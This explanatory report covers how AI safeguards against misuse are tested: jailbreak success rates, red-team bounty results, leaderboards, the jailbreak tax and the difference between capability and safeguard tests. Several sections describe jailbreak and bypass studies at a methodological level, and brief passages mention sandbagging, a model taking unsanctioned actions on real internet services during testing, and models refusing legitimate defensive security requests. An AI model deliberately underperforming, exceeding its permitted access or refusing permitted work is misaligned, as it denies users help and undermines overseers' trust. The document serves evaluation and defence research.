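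The procedure does not cover the theft of a model's weights. It also does not specify how much resistance is enough, so a developer has to decide that before completing the last step.

### From effort to risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) proposes one way to determine whether safeguards hold. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The paper's example concerns an imaginary developer whose model, without safeguards, could help a novice cause large-scale harm. It defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend.

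Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represent the help someone trying to misuse the model would need. Red teamers then try to get the model to answer them, and the developer records how many requests each red teamer has gotten fulfilled over time. A reply scores 0 if it is no help and 1 if it is as helpful as a reply from the model without safeguards. The developer uses these records to estimate how long it takes to evade the safeguards for any given number of requests.

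Banning testers' accounts would slow the exercise and make the results erratic, so the developer measures the effect of bans separately. In the main test, it tells testers when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty. A second team works out how long an attacker would need to get a new account, which determines the size of the penalty. Experts estimate the effect of illegal methods that the testers can't try.

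The next step turns hours into risk. Suppose an attacker makes *Q* requests a day, so that *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days without safeguards, and that evading the safeguards for those requests takes another *E*(*r*) days. Let *u*(*t*) be the chance of success after *t* days with the unguarded model and *g*(*t*) the chance with the guarded one. Then

*g*(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *u*(*r*/*Q*).

Safeguards delay an attacker's success rather than lowering the chance of it. For example, an attacker who needs 100 requests for a 10% chance of success, and makes five a day, reaches that chance in 20 days without safeguards. If evading safeguards for those requests adds 40 days, reaching it takes 60 days, and an attacker who would give up after a month never does.

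The developer averages *g*(*t*) over the lengths of time attackers are willing to spend, then multiplies by the expected number of attempts a year and the expected damage from each success. Subtracting the risk that would exist without the assistant gives the model's uplift, in this case the added expected damage. The developer releases the model only if the estimated risk is below a threshold set in advance. AISI argues in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* that such thresholds would make release decisions transparent.

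The estimate stops being valid if somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, because *E*(*r*) then drops almost to zero for everyone who copies it. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the red team keep searching for jailbreaks after release, including on social media and black markets, and have the developer fix the safeguards or restrict access within a month of seeing the risk climb towards the threshold. In a simulation with example numbers, risk took three months to cross the threshold after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a month was fast enough. A month would be too slow for an attack that takes only a few days to prepare.

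The researchers call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, many of which are expert guesses. Some of its assumptions are false, for example that attackers would send a guarded model the same requests in the same order as an unguarded one. They argue that a developer can compensate by choosing sufficiently cautious numbers, but too much caution would cause false alarms.

### What each measure misses

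An attack success rate depends heavily on which attempts are counted. Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of red teamers' prompts on a Claude model with refusal training and no classifiers, and about 14% succeeded. In a different set of attacks, 86% succeeded against a newer version of the same model. The researchers had filtered that second set to keep only attacks that worked on an unguarded model. They had not filtered the red teamers' prompts, and even a model with no safety training gave harmful answers to only about 16% of them, probably because the testers had changed the meaning of the questions while trying to get them past the safeguards.

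MLCommons, an industry consortium, reports a "resilience gap", which is how far a model's rate of safe replies falls under attack. The gap helps distinguish poor resistance to attacks from a failure to refuse plainly worded harmful requests. However, a model that often answers such requests has a low rate of safe replies to begin with, so the rate can't fall much. A small gap is therefore a good sign only if the rate was high before the attack.

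A success rate also doesn't measure how useful the forbidden answers are. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested Claude Opus 4 on hard science questions under two attacks that had beaten an earlier defence. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one and 49% under the other. An attacker may therefore get past the safeguards but receive poor advice. This loss of accuracy is not dependable protection, because newer research cited by Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) in *AI Security Leaderboard* found that it disappears as models become more capable.

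The time needed to break a safeguard is closer to what a safety case requires. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk for AISI, Davies (2025) reported that the time needed to jailbreak some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months, although testers still broke every system. A single figure for a model can mislead. Davies described one model that took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful requests, because developers had concentrated on a few dangerous subjects. These figures also show how long specialists took to find a jailbreak. A beginner might need far longer, but might need only minutes to copy a jailbreak that someone else had found. The cost in money has the same weakness as a measure, and it also depends on the price of the model and the attacker's tools.

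Breadth, the share of requests that one method unlocks, shows whether an attacker can reuse that method. Researchers use different standards. Timm and colleagues require success on at least 75% of the requests in a domain, while Clymer and colleagues require the same response that unrestricted access would give. The choice of questions matters as much as the standard. In the exercise by Sharma and colleagues, the easiest of ten questions was answered in more than 30 reports and the hardest in four. If an attacker needs the answer to the hardest question, a method that works on the other nine may be of little use.

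Some of these measures could be combined. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed grading each jailbreak by the capability it unlocks, its scope and how easy it is to use. The proposal is modeled on CVSS, the scale security teams use to rate software flaws.

None of these measures would count against a system that refused everything, so testers also measure wrongful refusals. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page describes a test of 450 prompts that pairs harmless questions that sound dangerous with similar questions that are dangerous. The page lists the test as saturated, meaning that it no longer separates models well. Developers can also count refusals in real traffic, nearly all of which is legitimate, but the average may hide frequent refusals for a few people. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers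 increased wrongful refusals more noticeably for questions about chemistry, so a low overall rate may understate the effect on chemists.

### The arithmetic of repeated attacks

Gray Swan puts the chance that one attempt gets help with chemical weapons from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 1.4%. By the formula for repeated attempts, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts succeeds at least once with probability

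1 − 0.986^100 ≈ 0.76.

A safeguard that stops 98.6% of attempts would thus fail about three persistent attackers in four.

Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate an attacker's chance of success. If the 1.4% comes from a few methods that always work and many that never do, repeating a failed one 100 times gains nothing. But an attacker who learns from each refusal may do better than the formula predicts. Gray Swan's figures for a public competition suggest that the chances vary widely. Participants succeeded on 2.8% of attempts and made more than 1,200 attempts each on average. If every attempt had a 2.8% chance, anyone who made 200 would almost certainly succeed, yet only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants broke any model. Some of the others probably gave up early, but skill must account for part of the difference.

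Account bans limit how many attempts an attacker gets. If the developer closes an account after ten failed attempts, the chance of success before the ban is 1 − 0.986^10, or about 13%. Reaching 100 attempts, and with them a 76% chance of success, takes ten accounts. If each account takes a day's work and a new identity, the attacker needs ten days' work and ten identities, and the developer may notice the pattern before then. Testers who have permission to attack without being banned don't face this limit, so their success rate alone makes the system look weaker than it is against an ordinary user.

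Suppose that 300 random attempts to bypass a safeguard all fail. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of 300 failures is (1 − *p*)^300, which is about 5% when *p* is 1%. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below roughly 1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is close to 3 divided by the number of trials.

The rate could still be above zero. At 1%, an attacker with 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The limit also applies only to attempts drawn from the same pool, and real attackers don't choose their methods at random. It also holds only if the grader catches every break, and the automated grader that Timm and colleagues used missed 23.6% of them. At that miss rate, 300 trials without a recorded break would only show that the rate is below about 1.3%.

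### Constitutional Classifiers

The best-documented test of a safeguard began with a system that Sharma and colleagues built at Anthropic. They wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and used a language model to generate examples of each. They then trained two classifiers on these examples, one to check what users write and another to check the model's reply as it appears.

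Anthropic invited 405 of the 800 people who applied to attack a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. Each tried to get the model to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for a reward of up to $15,000. Anthropic says the exercise lasted two months. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs and self-reports that participants spent a total of 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

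The participants submitted 113 reports. None contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's, though nine contained more than six answers at that level. When the researchers required full detail, no report had more than five. The most successful reports mainly exploited weaknesses in the grading, not in the classifiers, so some of the apparent successes were probably of little use to an attacker. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak because a programming error let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the reply.

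The prototype achieved this by refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would make a product unusable. A later version added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and blocked more than 95% of a set of automated attacks, but the human red teamers never attacked it.

Anthropic then opened a public jailbreaking challenge in February 2025. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats. Four teams shared $55,000 for passing all eight levels. One team used a universal jailbreak, another used one that was borderline universal, and the other two needed several separate jailbreaks. The prototype had been hard to break in the earlier exercise, but this challenge showed that a usable version could still be broken.

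Cunningham and colleagues then tested four generations of the system. They counted a break as serious if a method got the system to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model, and as universal if it got the system to answer all eight.

| System | Attempts | Serious breaks | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, with separate checks on prompts and replies | 695,000 | 13 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
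| One classifier that reads prompt and reply together | 226,000 | 2 | 1, after 100 hours |
| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious cases to a better one | 569,000 | 5 | None in the bounty programme |
| Production version, which also reads the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | None |

Expert red teamers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks in the third system, using automated tools and substantial effort. The "none" in its row therefore applies only to testers in the bounty programme.

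In an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, attackers made 198,000 attempts on the production version and found one serious break. The system refused only 0.05% of real traffic. It had the lowest rate of serious breaks per attempt, but a single break is weak evidence that it was harder to break. If it had been as easy to break as the oldest system, that many attempts would have produced 3.7 serious breaks on average, but there would still have been about a 12% chance of one or none. The stronger evidence of progress is that refusals and running costs fell with no sign that the system had become easier to break.

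### Three current scoreboards

FAR.AI, a research non-profit, compared companies in July 2026 by attacking four flagship models in the same way. Timm and colleagues prepared 1,500 attacks from mostly public methods. A program assembled 1,000 of them at random, and an experienced red teamer specified the other 500. The 360 harmful requests covered five domains, with 72 in each: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

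Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers tested the attacks in three rounds. To advance, an attack had to succeed on at least half of 8 requests in a domain, then on at least half of another 24. The researchers ran the remaining attacks on all 72 requests and counted those that succeeded on at least 75% as universal jailbreaks for that model and domain.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
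|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

For Grok and Gemini, the cost is the money spent divided by the number of jailbreaks found. Another formula estimates the cost for an attacker who tries candidate jailbreaks in turn and stops at the first that works. It gives $307 to $581 for Gemini in the four domains where its safeguards failed. The headline result that two models' safeguards were broken for under $300 each therefore depends on the formula, though the ranking of the models by cost is the same under both. Both formulas assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software.

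FAR.AI found no working attacks on Claude or GPT, so it used the rule of three to estimate the cost of finding one. It took the highest success rate consistent with finding none and calculated the cost at that rate, which is a lower limit. The limit is the same for both models, so it can't show which is stronger. It also applies only to fixed attacks like those in the test, because FAR.AI left out methods that adapt to the target's replies. By August, according to AI Frontiers, someone had found a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

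*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, overstates one result. It describes the $58 attack on Grok 4.5 as drawing out harmful information "across every domain we tested", but Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for that model in biology. Finding none in biology is weaker evidence than finding none in cyber would be, because the grader missed a third of the real breaks in biology, compared with 11% in cyber. An attack that worked on every biology request might therefore be recorded as succeeding on only about 67% of them, below the 75% threshold. The test can still detect universal jailbreaks in biology, since ten attacks passed the threshold there on the older Grok 4.3.

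Gray Swan tests 54 models and measures the chance that a single attempt to bypass their safeguards succeeds. The attacks come from public competitions, and some run over several messages. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. In November 2026, 1.4% of chemical and 2.9% of biological attempts succeeded against GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 5.7% and 6.2% against Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

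The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis launched its index on 1 December 2026. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes a score that combines four public evaluations with one of the firm's own, which tests whether refusals hold up under common attacks. Each model receives harmful requests and harmless ones on the same subjects. The score combines the share of harmful requests the model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, giving more weight to refusals. The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, and leaves out subjects such as bias, where the right answer is a matter of judgement.

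### Why the rankings need not agree

A model can do well on one of these scoreboards and badly on another even when both tests are run correctly. If testers tried 1,000 attack methods on the same 100 requests, model A might comply in 2% of attempts, with no single method working on more than a few requests. Against model B, 999 of the methods might always fail and the last one work on every request. A measure like Gray Swan's would score model B as twenty times safer, because only 0.1% of attempts succeed. A measure like FAR.AI's would rank model B below model A, because only model B has a universal jailbreak.

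Counting wrongful refusals can change the ranking again. A developer whose classifiers block nearly everything about chemistry will do well in tests by FAR.AI and Gray Swan, which measure whether harmful requests succeed, but will lose points with Artificial Analysis for refusing harmless ones.

The scoreboards also test different systems. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, where classifiers may be running, and runs open-weight models itself without classifiers. The open-weight results fairly reflect what an attacker with a downloaded copy would face, but they show little about how the same model would perform behind a company's filters. The cloud company Ubicloud excludes any prompt that a provider blocks before it reaches the model. If a provider blocks 900 of 1,000 attacks and 20 of the remaining 100 succeed, the attack success rate for the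 whole service is 2%, which is the figure that matters to someone buying it. Ubicloud's method would give 20%, which is more relevant for anyone who wants to run the model without those filters.

Even tests with the same name may differ. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page reports results from sending each of 400 harmful requests directly, whereas the original HarmBench evaluation used 16 attack methods and a different grader. A model could refuse nearly all the direct requests and still do badly on the original evaluation.

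### Proposals for a common standard

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, makes seven recommendations for safeguards against biological misuse in *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*. Two of them would make safeguards easier to compare. Companies would report results on shared benchmarks for each type of biological risk, along with the rate of wrongful refusals. They would also report in a standard form how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs after a bypass. Reporting that performance would distinguish a jailbreak that yields expert advice from one that produces confused answers.

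Another recommendation is to separately assess each major way of offering a model. For example, Fable and Mythos have the same weights but different safeguards, so one score could not describe both.

GovAI also wants developers to specify how safeguards will get stronger as a model's biological uplift grows, and to report how they reassess them after new findings, since a better attack can make earlier test results out of date. The remaining two recommendations address how safeguards can hinder scientific research. Developers would give vetted researchers access with fewer restrictions and compensate with closer oversight, so that biologists with legitimate questions don't have to depend on a classifier tuned to block unvetted users.

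These recommendations don't establish how strong safeguards must be. GovAI notes that current evaluations focus on model-level safeguards and neglect access controls and monitoring after release, including the account bans that can make 100 attempts difficult. It outlines a preliminary framework for testing all the layers and combining the results into "safeguard levels", each adequate against a particular kind of attacker.

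## How capability testing differs from bypassing safeguards

A capability test measures whether a model can do something, while a safeguard test measures whether anything stops a person from getting the model to do it. Testers may send similar prompts in both and even get the same replies, so a transcript alone often doesn't show which test they were running.

| | Capability test | Safeguard test |
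|---|---|---|
| Object tested | The model, with the prompts and tools that bring out its best work | The system an attacker would face, including refusal training, classifiers and account monitoring |
| Success condition | The model completes the task correctly | The tester gets help that the safeguards should have blocked |
| Access needed | A version with as few safeguards as possible | The safeguards switched on, with the access an attacker would have |
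| What a finding leads to | A decision about which safeguards the model needs | A repair and a retest |

The success condition is often the quickest way to tell the two kinds of test apart. In AISI's hacking tests, a model succeeds if it finds the hidden string without breaking the rules. xAI's *Grok 4 model card* (2025) instead reports a "response rate", the share of harmful queries that the model answered, whether correctly or not.

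The two kinds of test also need nearly opposite settings. When AISI ran hacking tests on GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, it had the model's cyber classifiers disabled to measure the underlying capability. OpenAI (2026) notes that such configurations don't reflect how its models ordinarily behave in public use.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes how developers set capability thresholds in advance, test whether a model has reached one, and add safeguards if the model could enable serious harm without them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for example, the company treats all three GPT-5.6 models as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and built safeguards to match. It does not treat the hacking ability as a fault to remove, because it also helps people find and fix vulnerabilities.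 According to the same card, OpenAI responds to jailbreaks differently, by reproducing them, mitigating them and testing again.

### The chance of getting useful help

An attacker gets useful help only if a request gets past the safeguards and the model then answers it competently. The chance of both is

P(useful harmful help) = P(past the safeguards) × P(competent answer, once past).

The formula doesn't assume that the two events are independent, because the last term counts only the attempts that got past the safeguards.

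Suppose a model without safeguards solves 40 of 100 harmful tasks. Testers then try the same tasks on the version with safeguards, and ten attempts get past them. Two of those ten produce a correct answer, so the chance of useful help is 2%. A grader who counts only correct answers would report that figure as the attack success rate, but one who counts every reply that isn't a refusal would report 10%.

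A much weaker model with no safeguards could also score 2%. It would accept all 100 requests and get two of them right, so its chance of giving useful help would be 1.00 × 0.02.

| System | Attempts that get through | Correct answers | Accuracy once past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model, unguarded | 100 of 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Strong model, guarded | 10 of 100 | 2 | 20% |
| Weak model, no safeguards | 100 of 100 | 2 | 2% |

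The guarded strong model is more dangerous than its score suggests. If someone finds an attack that gets every request past the safeguards, the model will give 20 correct answers at its present accuracy, and 40 if the attack doesn't make its answers worse. A better bypass wouldn't change the weak model's score, because that model has no safeguards. Better prompts or tools might still improve its score, and a capability test would check whether they do.

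Ten answers are too few to show that bypassing the safeguards halved the strong model's accuracy, as the table might suggest. If the true accuracy had stayed at 40%, the model would still have had about a 17% chance of getting two or fewer right out of ten. The ten tasks that got through may also have been harder than the other 90. Testers can check this by seeing how the unguarded model did on the same ten tasks.

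### Testing guarded and unguarded versions together

CSET proposed in 2025 that tests of a model's guardrails should perhaps always include an unguarded version of the model for comparison. In the example, the strong model's score would fall from 40% without safeguards to 2% with them. The weak model would score 2% either way, since safeguards could hardly lower a score that low. The unguarded score indicates how much harmful help a model could give if its safeguards fail, and the gap between the two scores indicates how much the safeguards reduce that help under the attacks tested.

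CSET also suggests measuring the edit distance between the prompts that testers needed for each version. Edit distance is roughly the number of changes it takes to turn one text into another, so it could help researchers see how much people must alter a request before the model complies. It would be a poor measure of effort, though, because a small change can take a long time to find.

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader case for testing a model both before and after safety mitigations are applied. It explains what each combination of results would mean for a company deciding whether to release the model.

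| | Refuses dangerous requests reliably | Often complies |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous capability found | Probably safe to release, even with downloadable weights | May be safe to release, but the safeguards need work before a more capable model arrives |
| Dangerous capability found | May be safe behind a restricted service if the company protects the weights and prevents bypasses | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

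The researchers applied this scheme to four models of the time, using questions about chemistry relevant to weapons. GPT-4o and o1 had similar knowledge, with 70–75% accuracy, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with only 10–15%. If a company considered 60% accuracy too dangerous, GPT-4o would need stronger safeguards before release, while o1 might be safe behind a restricted service. If the company accepted accuracy up to 80%, both might be suitable for release, and GPT-4o's compliance would be a warning about future models. The comparison doesn't show where that limit should be. The results were only illustrative, since the set of dangerous requests contained just 39 questions.

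One objection is that a company needs only one good argument that its model is safe. If the model can't do anything dangerous, it may not matter whether it refuses harmful requests. Bowen and colleagues reply that testing refusals still shows whether the same methods are likely to work on the next model, which may be more capable. They accept that someone could steal an unguarded version made for testing, and recommend restricting access to it.

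A more practical difficulty is getting two versions of a model that differ only in their safeguards. Developers may train a model to refuse requests at the same time as they train it to be useful, so there may be no earlier version that is equally capable but unguarded, and they have to make one. Bowen and colleagues also found that Meta had described some tests of its Llama models as "without guardrails" although the models kept refusing requests. The score from such a test mixes refusals with real failures, so the comparison no longer isolates the effect of the safeguards.

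### A refusal that looks like inability

In August 2026 OpenAI measured how often its models would respond to requests for advanced hacking work, such as building a chain of exploits. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, and 2.0% with its system-level safeguards switched off, so the model's trained refusals were enough to stop nearly all of them. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version for approved security researchers, completed 95.0%.

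These figures can't be read as capability scores, because Sol refused 98% of one set of hacking requests but did better than the Cyber version at another hacking task. That task was ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop a flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a full attack. Sol, running without system-level safeguards, scored higher under the standard limit of 300 turns, though the gap narrowed when OpenAI allowed 600.

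The Cyber version differs from Sol in more than its safeguards, because OpenAI also trained it to be better at specialised security work. So when it beats Sol, as it did on the ExploitGym test, the result doesn't show how much of the difference comes from new skill and how much from fewer refusals.

Testers can avoid mistaking a refusal for a lack of capability by counting refusals separately from wrong answers. This is harder when a model sandbags, or deliberately underperforms, because it may give a poor answer without openly refusing.

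### Answers that get worse after a bypass

Researchers before Cunningham and colleagues also found that a bypass can make a model's answers worse. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce an attack with a published success rate of 43% against GPT-4, but generally got vacuous or incoherent replies. They argue that many earlier studies exaggerated how well jailbreaks work by counting any reply that wasn't a refusal as a success.

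Their alternative, StrongREJECT, is a set of 313 forbidden requests with an automated grader. The grader gives each reply a score of

(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A refusal scores zero, and so does a willing reply that is neither specific nor convincing. The researchers compared several graders with human ratings of 1,361 replies. A program that looked for phrases of refusal rated the replies 0.48 points too high on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The StrongREJECT grader was only about 0.01 too high.

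To find out why so many replies were poor, Souly and colleagues tested 37 attacks where refusals couldn't affect the result. They used the attacks on a model with no safety training and on harmless exam questions for GPT-4o. In both experiments, the attacks that best overcame refusals tended to produce worse answers. Still, an attacker who chose the best attack for each request would nearly always get a perfect score.

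A convincing answer may be false, however, and the StrongREJECT grader measures how convincing an answer is. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, used questions with known answers instead. They made models refuse ordinary mathematics and biology, bypassed the refusals, and checked whether the answers were right. They define the jailbreak tax as the share of accuracy that a bypass costs:

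(accuracy without safeguards − accuracy once past them) / accuracy without safeguards.

In the invented example above, the tax is (0.40 − 0.20) / 0.40, or 50%. In the experiments it ranged from almost zero to 92%, depending on the attack. Attacks with similar success rates could have very different taxes, so the success rate did not show how good the answers were.

The researchers also tested refusals that a developer had trained into a model. They reworded school mathematics problems to be about things like bombs, which made Claude 3.5 Haiku refuse most of them. Some attacks then got an answer more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by as much as 26%. The odd wording alone might have confused the model, so the researchers also made versions about harmless things like unicorns and kept only the problems that the model could solve in that form.

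Nikolić and colleagues tested three sizes of Llama 3.1 and found no sign that more capable models lose less accuracy when jailbroken. Newer evidence suggests they do. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using harmless science questions, most of them about biology. On average, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning effort lost 7.7%. The strongest attack reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by about 2%.

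The jailbreaks reduced performance more on questions that required more reasoning. Across all the models, the loss averaged 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 12.0% on a biology test that depends mainly on recall. In a preliminary experiment with a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals working as an agent, a selection of the jailbreaks reduced performance by 40%. A jailbreak may therefore impair long tasks even if it barely affects single answers.

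The study is also limited to one company's models, and most of its attacks don't defeat that company's current classifiers. Jailbreaks might also reduce accuracy on harmful tasks by more or less than they did on the harmless questions. Even so, Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on the jailbreak tax in a safety case, and the result for the strongest attack supports that advice. If the guarded model in the example lost 7.7% of its accuracy instead of half, the ten successful bypasses would yield about 3.7 correct answers on average, close to the four expected with no loss. Nearly all of the protection would then have to come from stopping the bypass.

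### Measuring capability without an unguarded model

Outside researchers often can't access a version of the model without safeguards, so they may bypass the safeguards to find out what the model can do. If they use the number of correct answers to estimate the model's ability, they are running a capability test, even though they use the methods of a safeguard test. Whether their aim justifies the bypass is a separate, ethical question.

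A correct answer obtained through a jailbreak shows that the model can do the task and that its safeguards failed to stop it. A wrong answer is much weaker evidence about capability, because the jailbreak may have caused the error. The resulting score is a lower bound on capability, and it may be far too low if the jailbreak greatly reduces the model's accuracy, an effect called the jailbreak tax.

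Bowen and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of four models by estimating capability from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, which test knowledge relevant to weapons but are harmless enough that the models almost never refused them. To test compliance, they had a language model rewrite the questions as open-ended requests and kept those that a classifier judged unsafe. The capability estimate required no bypass, but choosing the right answer from a list is easier than planning a procedure, so a high score doesn't show that the model could guide someone through one.

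The better solution is for developers to give researchers access to versions of their models without safeguards, as Nikolić and colleagues recommend. This access also carries risks, because a setup that is good for measuring a dangerous ability makes it easier for the model to use that ability. During AISI's July tests, GPT-5.6 Sol had live internet access and its classifiers were disabled. OpenAI reports that the model twice took unsanctioned actions involving real services outside the simulated network. AISI had not told the agents what they were allowed to do on the open internet.

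### Safeguards that anyone can remove

When a developer publishes a model's weights, people can retrain the model to stop refusing and run it without the developer's classifiers. Someone able to do this is almost certain to get past the safeguards, so their chance of getting useful help is about the same as the model's accuracy without safeguards.

Retraining a model to comply with requests need not damage it much. Bowen and colleagues tested versions of Llama 3 retrained this way, which refused far less often and kept their accuracy on the chemistry questions. Retraining was also one of the methods that largely preserved accuracy in the experiments by Nikolić and colleagues. A developer therefore can't count on a jailbreak tax to protect an open-weight model.

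Capability is the main question before an open release, because users can remove the safeguards from their own copies. A 99% refusal rate on harmful requests describes how an unmodified copy will behave, which matters if most users never change it, but it is almost no evidence of what a determined attacker could do. If testers can't get a version without safeguards to do anything dangerous, even with good elicitation, weak refusals are a smaller concern, though better prompts or tools could later change that result.

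### Hard tasks and accidental failures

A tester who finds a prompt that helps a model solve an abstract puzzle it had failed has elicited a capability. The prompt has not bypassed a safeguard, even if it is as strange as any jailbreak. A tester can check this by considering whether the result would change with the safeguards switched off, because if it wouldn't, the test isn't measuring them.

The subject of a task doesn't always show whether the result reflects a model's capabilities or its safeguards. A model might score badly on a test about common diseases because a classifier wrongly blocked a third of the questions, even though none were dangerous.

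Some failures belong to neither test. In one DEF CON task, for example, contestants tried to get a chatbot to state a wrong answer to a mathematics problem. The model might well have been able to solve the problem, and no safeguard existed to prevent wrong arithmetic. The contestants were testing the chatbot's reliability, which is useful to know but is weak evidence of its best performance or how well it resists misuse.

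### Legitimate requests that a model refuses

In computer security, defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. A company may scan its own network for vulnerabilities in order to fix them, and an attacker may run the same scan to break in. If a model refuses to help the company, its safeguards have wrongly blocked a legitimate request. The refusal doesn't show that the model is unable to help, and no attacker has bypassed the safeguards.

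Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, measured how often models refuse to help defenders, using 2,390 exchanges from a competition where students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request had a legitimate purpose, but models refused 12.2% outright. The rate was 43.8% for system hardening, which means closing weaknesses before an attacker can use them, and zero for reading logs. Refusals were more common when a request contained words associated with attacks. Telling the model that they had authorisation didn't help students and seemed to make refusal more likely.

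A test that counts every refusal as a success would give these models credit for failing the students. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how Scale AI, which tests models for clients, tries to avoid this. Its graders give each conversation two scores. They first rate how harmful the request is, before reading the reply, because a dangerous reply can make an innocent question look malicious. They then rate how much closer the reply brought the user to causing harm, by considering what the user would still have to supply. A user who receives a working program only has to find a target, but one who receives an explanation of the attack also has to write the program.

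The two scores together determine how serious the finding is. If the model returns a working vulnerability scanner, Scale rates it as a medium problem when the user asked for a way to check their own code, and as a critical one when the user named a target. Testers also write four versions of a request on the same topic, from less to more risky. They check that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises, and they also count it as a failure if the model refuses a legitimate version.

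In September 2026 Scale sent 1,849 prompts about cyber misuse to six models. Another language model recorded a violation if the reply was meant for attack and specific enough to act on. An open-weight model did worst, with violations on 44% of the prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed below 16%, and the best two were below 1%.

These percentages combine willingness with ability, as the 2% in the worked example does. A model could score low by refusing or by giving vague answers, and the total doesn't show which. It also doesn't show whether the programs would have worked, since a reply only had to be specific enough to act on. Oathout and colleagues recommend testing models as agents that write and run code, then having security experts judge the results. The violation rate leaves out wrongful refusals too, which Scale tests for with requests at different levels of risk.

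A developer can respond to wrongful refusals by improving its safeguards or by removing some of them for certain users. OpenAI took the second approach with Daybreak, its programme for security professionals. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) explains that one tier provides GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber safeguards and the other provides GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI recommends the first tier for most defenders, but the 2.0% completion rate on advanced requests suggests that it will not help much with the most sensitive work.

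### The dispute over the term

Some of the confusion between the two tests comes from the term "red teaming", which some people use more broadly than others. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) defines it as a "limit-seeking, non-malicious, manual activity", based on interviews with people who attack language models, many of them outside any official team. The Frontier Model Forum's definition, which *STAR* (2024) adopts, covers a structured search for harmful capabilities as well as harmful outputs. Under either definition, someone exploring how much a model knows about viruses could be red teaming it.

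Others use "red teaming" only for tests in which people act as attackers. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* defines it as methodically probing a system "as an adversary would". Most participants in CSET's workshop agreed that it involves adversarial methods, but CSET also records the view that it now includes safety tests where nobody imitates an adversary. In interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), people at contract red-teaming firms described it as adversarial simulation, while a risk manager described it as testing in advance to prevent harmful output.

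The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because "adversarial" has more than one meaning. *STAR* calls red teaming adversarial because the tester intends to bring out undesirable behaviour. A tester who searches for insulting mistranslations is adversarial in this sense, even though such mistranslations can occur without an attacker. A much stricter meaning would require the tester to imitate a particular kind of attacker, with limited budget and skill.

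The broad usage includes accidental failures and testers without security training. *Reality Check* (2025) describes public red teaming, in which ordinary people look for problems experts may not anticipate, such as failures in other languages or cultures. A definition that required them to act like attackers might discourage that work. But under the broad usage, "we red teamed the model" could refer to almost any test. CSET warned in 2023 that if lawmakers treated red teaming as another name for AI testing, a legal requirement to do it would be open to interpretation. A company might then comply by looking for math errors, without ever testing its safeguards.

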